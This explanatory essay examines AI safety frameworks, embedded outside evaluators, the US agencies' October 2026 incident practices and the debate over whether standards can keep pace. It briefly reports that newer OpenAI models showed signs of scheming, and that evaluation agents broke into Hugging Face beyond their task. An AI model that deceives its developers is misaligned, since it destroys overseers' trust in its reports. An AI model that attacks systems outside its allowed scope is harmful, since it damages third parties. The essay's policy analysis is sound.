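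*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of AI companies' safety frameworks. The danger levels are vague enough for reasonable people to disagree about whether a model has reached one, companies define them differently, and outsiders can't easily check them. The frameworks also lacked clear mechanisms for regular updates. When OpenAI wrote its first framework, its latest public model was GPT-4. Thirteen months later, its newer models showed signs of scheming (pursuing hidden aims while deceiving their developers), which the framework didn't cover.

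A company can also weaken its own rules when it revises them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A standards body can weaken a standard too, but it has to persuade its members first.

Agreements with outside evaluators also avoid the problem of outdated tests, because the evaluator decides what to examine at the time of the evaluation. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research,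 Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. But a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't choose its examiner or negotiate the terms. The two companies' terms also differ, and evaluators at different developers need not run the same tests. The agreements make it more likely that a knowledgeable outsider sees a model, but they don't give the public a common measure for comparing developers.

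### Incident practices as a test of speed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the next month and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents while a developer trains or evaluates AI.

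That is three months from the incident to government guidance. After the 1988 worm, NIST took three years to publish its first guide to incident response. But the request for the new guidance was older than the break-in, so there are other dates to count from:

| Counted from | Lag to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Almost 15 months |
| NIST workshop on AI incidents, 14 May 2026 | 5 months |
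| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | 3 months |

The plan asked NIST to work with industry to account for AI in standards, response frameworks, best practices and the equipment of response teams. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still asking whether the existing guidance was sufficient. They proposed starting with one piece of work on attacks against AI systems and another on harm from misuse or malfunction.

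The October document doesn't match either of them closely. It covers agents that break their operator's rules or controls without being told to. The National Law Review explains that if an attacker tricks an agent into doing so, the agencies count the action as instructed and treat it as a different problem. The break-in therefore probably affected what the agencies wrote first, although NIST presented the result as progress on the Action Plan. Much of what the plan asked for was still to come.

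The agencies had several advantages. They could build on NIST's experience of testing frontier models and on the third revision of SP 800-61, the incident guide that NIST had finished the year before. They also did not need to hold a ballot. The NIST centre that did this testing wrote the document with the NSA and CISA. The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A task group of NIST's AI consortium commented on the text, ExecutiveGov reports.

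The practices are voluntary, and the agencies state that they are not legal or compliance guidance. The National Law Review's contributor still expects them to become the standard for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. One reason to think so, according to Trout and colleagues, is that American courts deciding what counts as reasonable cybersecurity look to NIST's free framework far more often than to ISO/IEC 27001. If the same happens here, courts could apply the practices to developers that had no part in the consultation.

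The document also shows that reporting duties can become outdated, in this case because of how they define an incident. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as something that happens to a computer system or its information. At Hugging Face, the AI system was the attacker, and the agencies had to write a new definition to cover that.

### The dispute over pace

The pessimistic view is that formal standards can't keep up at all. Pistillo raises it as the main objection to his own proposal: capabilities emerge too quickly, experts may never agree on which of them lead to catastrophe, and an ISO standard usually takes about three years. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, come close to this view in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), although they rely more on legislators' and regulators' lack of expertise than on speed. They want governments to set the required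 outcomes and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. Those regulators could compete to find better methods and change them without a committee.

The best evidence for this view is that the documents written quickly in 2025 and 2026 all skipped the ballots. Licensed private regulators might create a different problem, though. A developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to pick an undemanding one, so the government would need its own way to tell good regulators from lax ones, which would again require it to judge tests.

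Others, including Pistillo of Apollo Research, think formal standards can keep up if the stable duties and the changing tests go into separate documents. In Pistillo's proposal, developers would first agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. They could do this quickly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Standards bodies would then refine the list with a wider group and update it regularly, and company frameworks or laws would refer to it without copying it. Pistillo's precedent is a tool for rating the energy efficiency of servers, which an industry consortium developed before it was included in an ISO/IEC standard.

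Trout and colleagues offer an older example of a private standard that became part of binding rules. In 1995, Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body founded by insurers, investigated a device that cuts the power when faulty wiring produces sparks. It published a standard for the device in late 1996, and the US National Electrical Code required the device from 1999. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents change far faster than electrical appliances.

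For federal computer security, NIST already separates the binding FIPS 200 from the longer list of controls in SP 800-53, yet more than seven years passed between the fourth and fifth revisions of that list. Separate documents make quick revision possible, but someone still needs the money and motive to do it. If standards start as an industry agreement, companies may also choose thresholds that suit them, and a standards body would find it hard to tighten a threshold that every developer has already built into its policies.

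The remaining position is that it is too early to fix standards. Anthropic argued in a July 2024 letter about a California bill that safety practices were so new that developers needed room to experiment, and that prescriptive rules could easily enforce the wrong practices. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* (2024) made a related case, calling for much more rigour before anyone relied on model evaluations for serious decisions. Trout and colleagues, who favour standards, also warn that a legislature could lock in one that is premature or slow to update.

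Three experts independently reviewed every problem in the SWE-bench Verified test before OpenAI released it, yet about a sixth of the problems turned out to be seriously flawed. OpenAI reported this only 18 months after the release, so a committee that adopted the test in 2025 would have had no easy way to know about the flaws.

The problem with waiting, as Collingridge described, is that a technology becomes harder to change as more people depend on it. Nobody has said how a committee would know when to stop waiting, and if models keep changing every few months, the methods for testing them may never settle. Anthropic did not oppose every rule. In September 2025 it endorsed Senate Bill 53, which set duties to publish and report but did not prescribe tests.

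Supporters of all three positions can therefore accept rules about records, reporting and access. They disagree about whether standards should include tests and pass marks, and there is still little evidence on that question. Among the documents that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 combines required scores with quarterly revision. It dates from 2025, so nobody can yet tell whether its scores predict which systems will cause harm.
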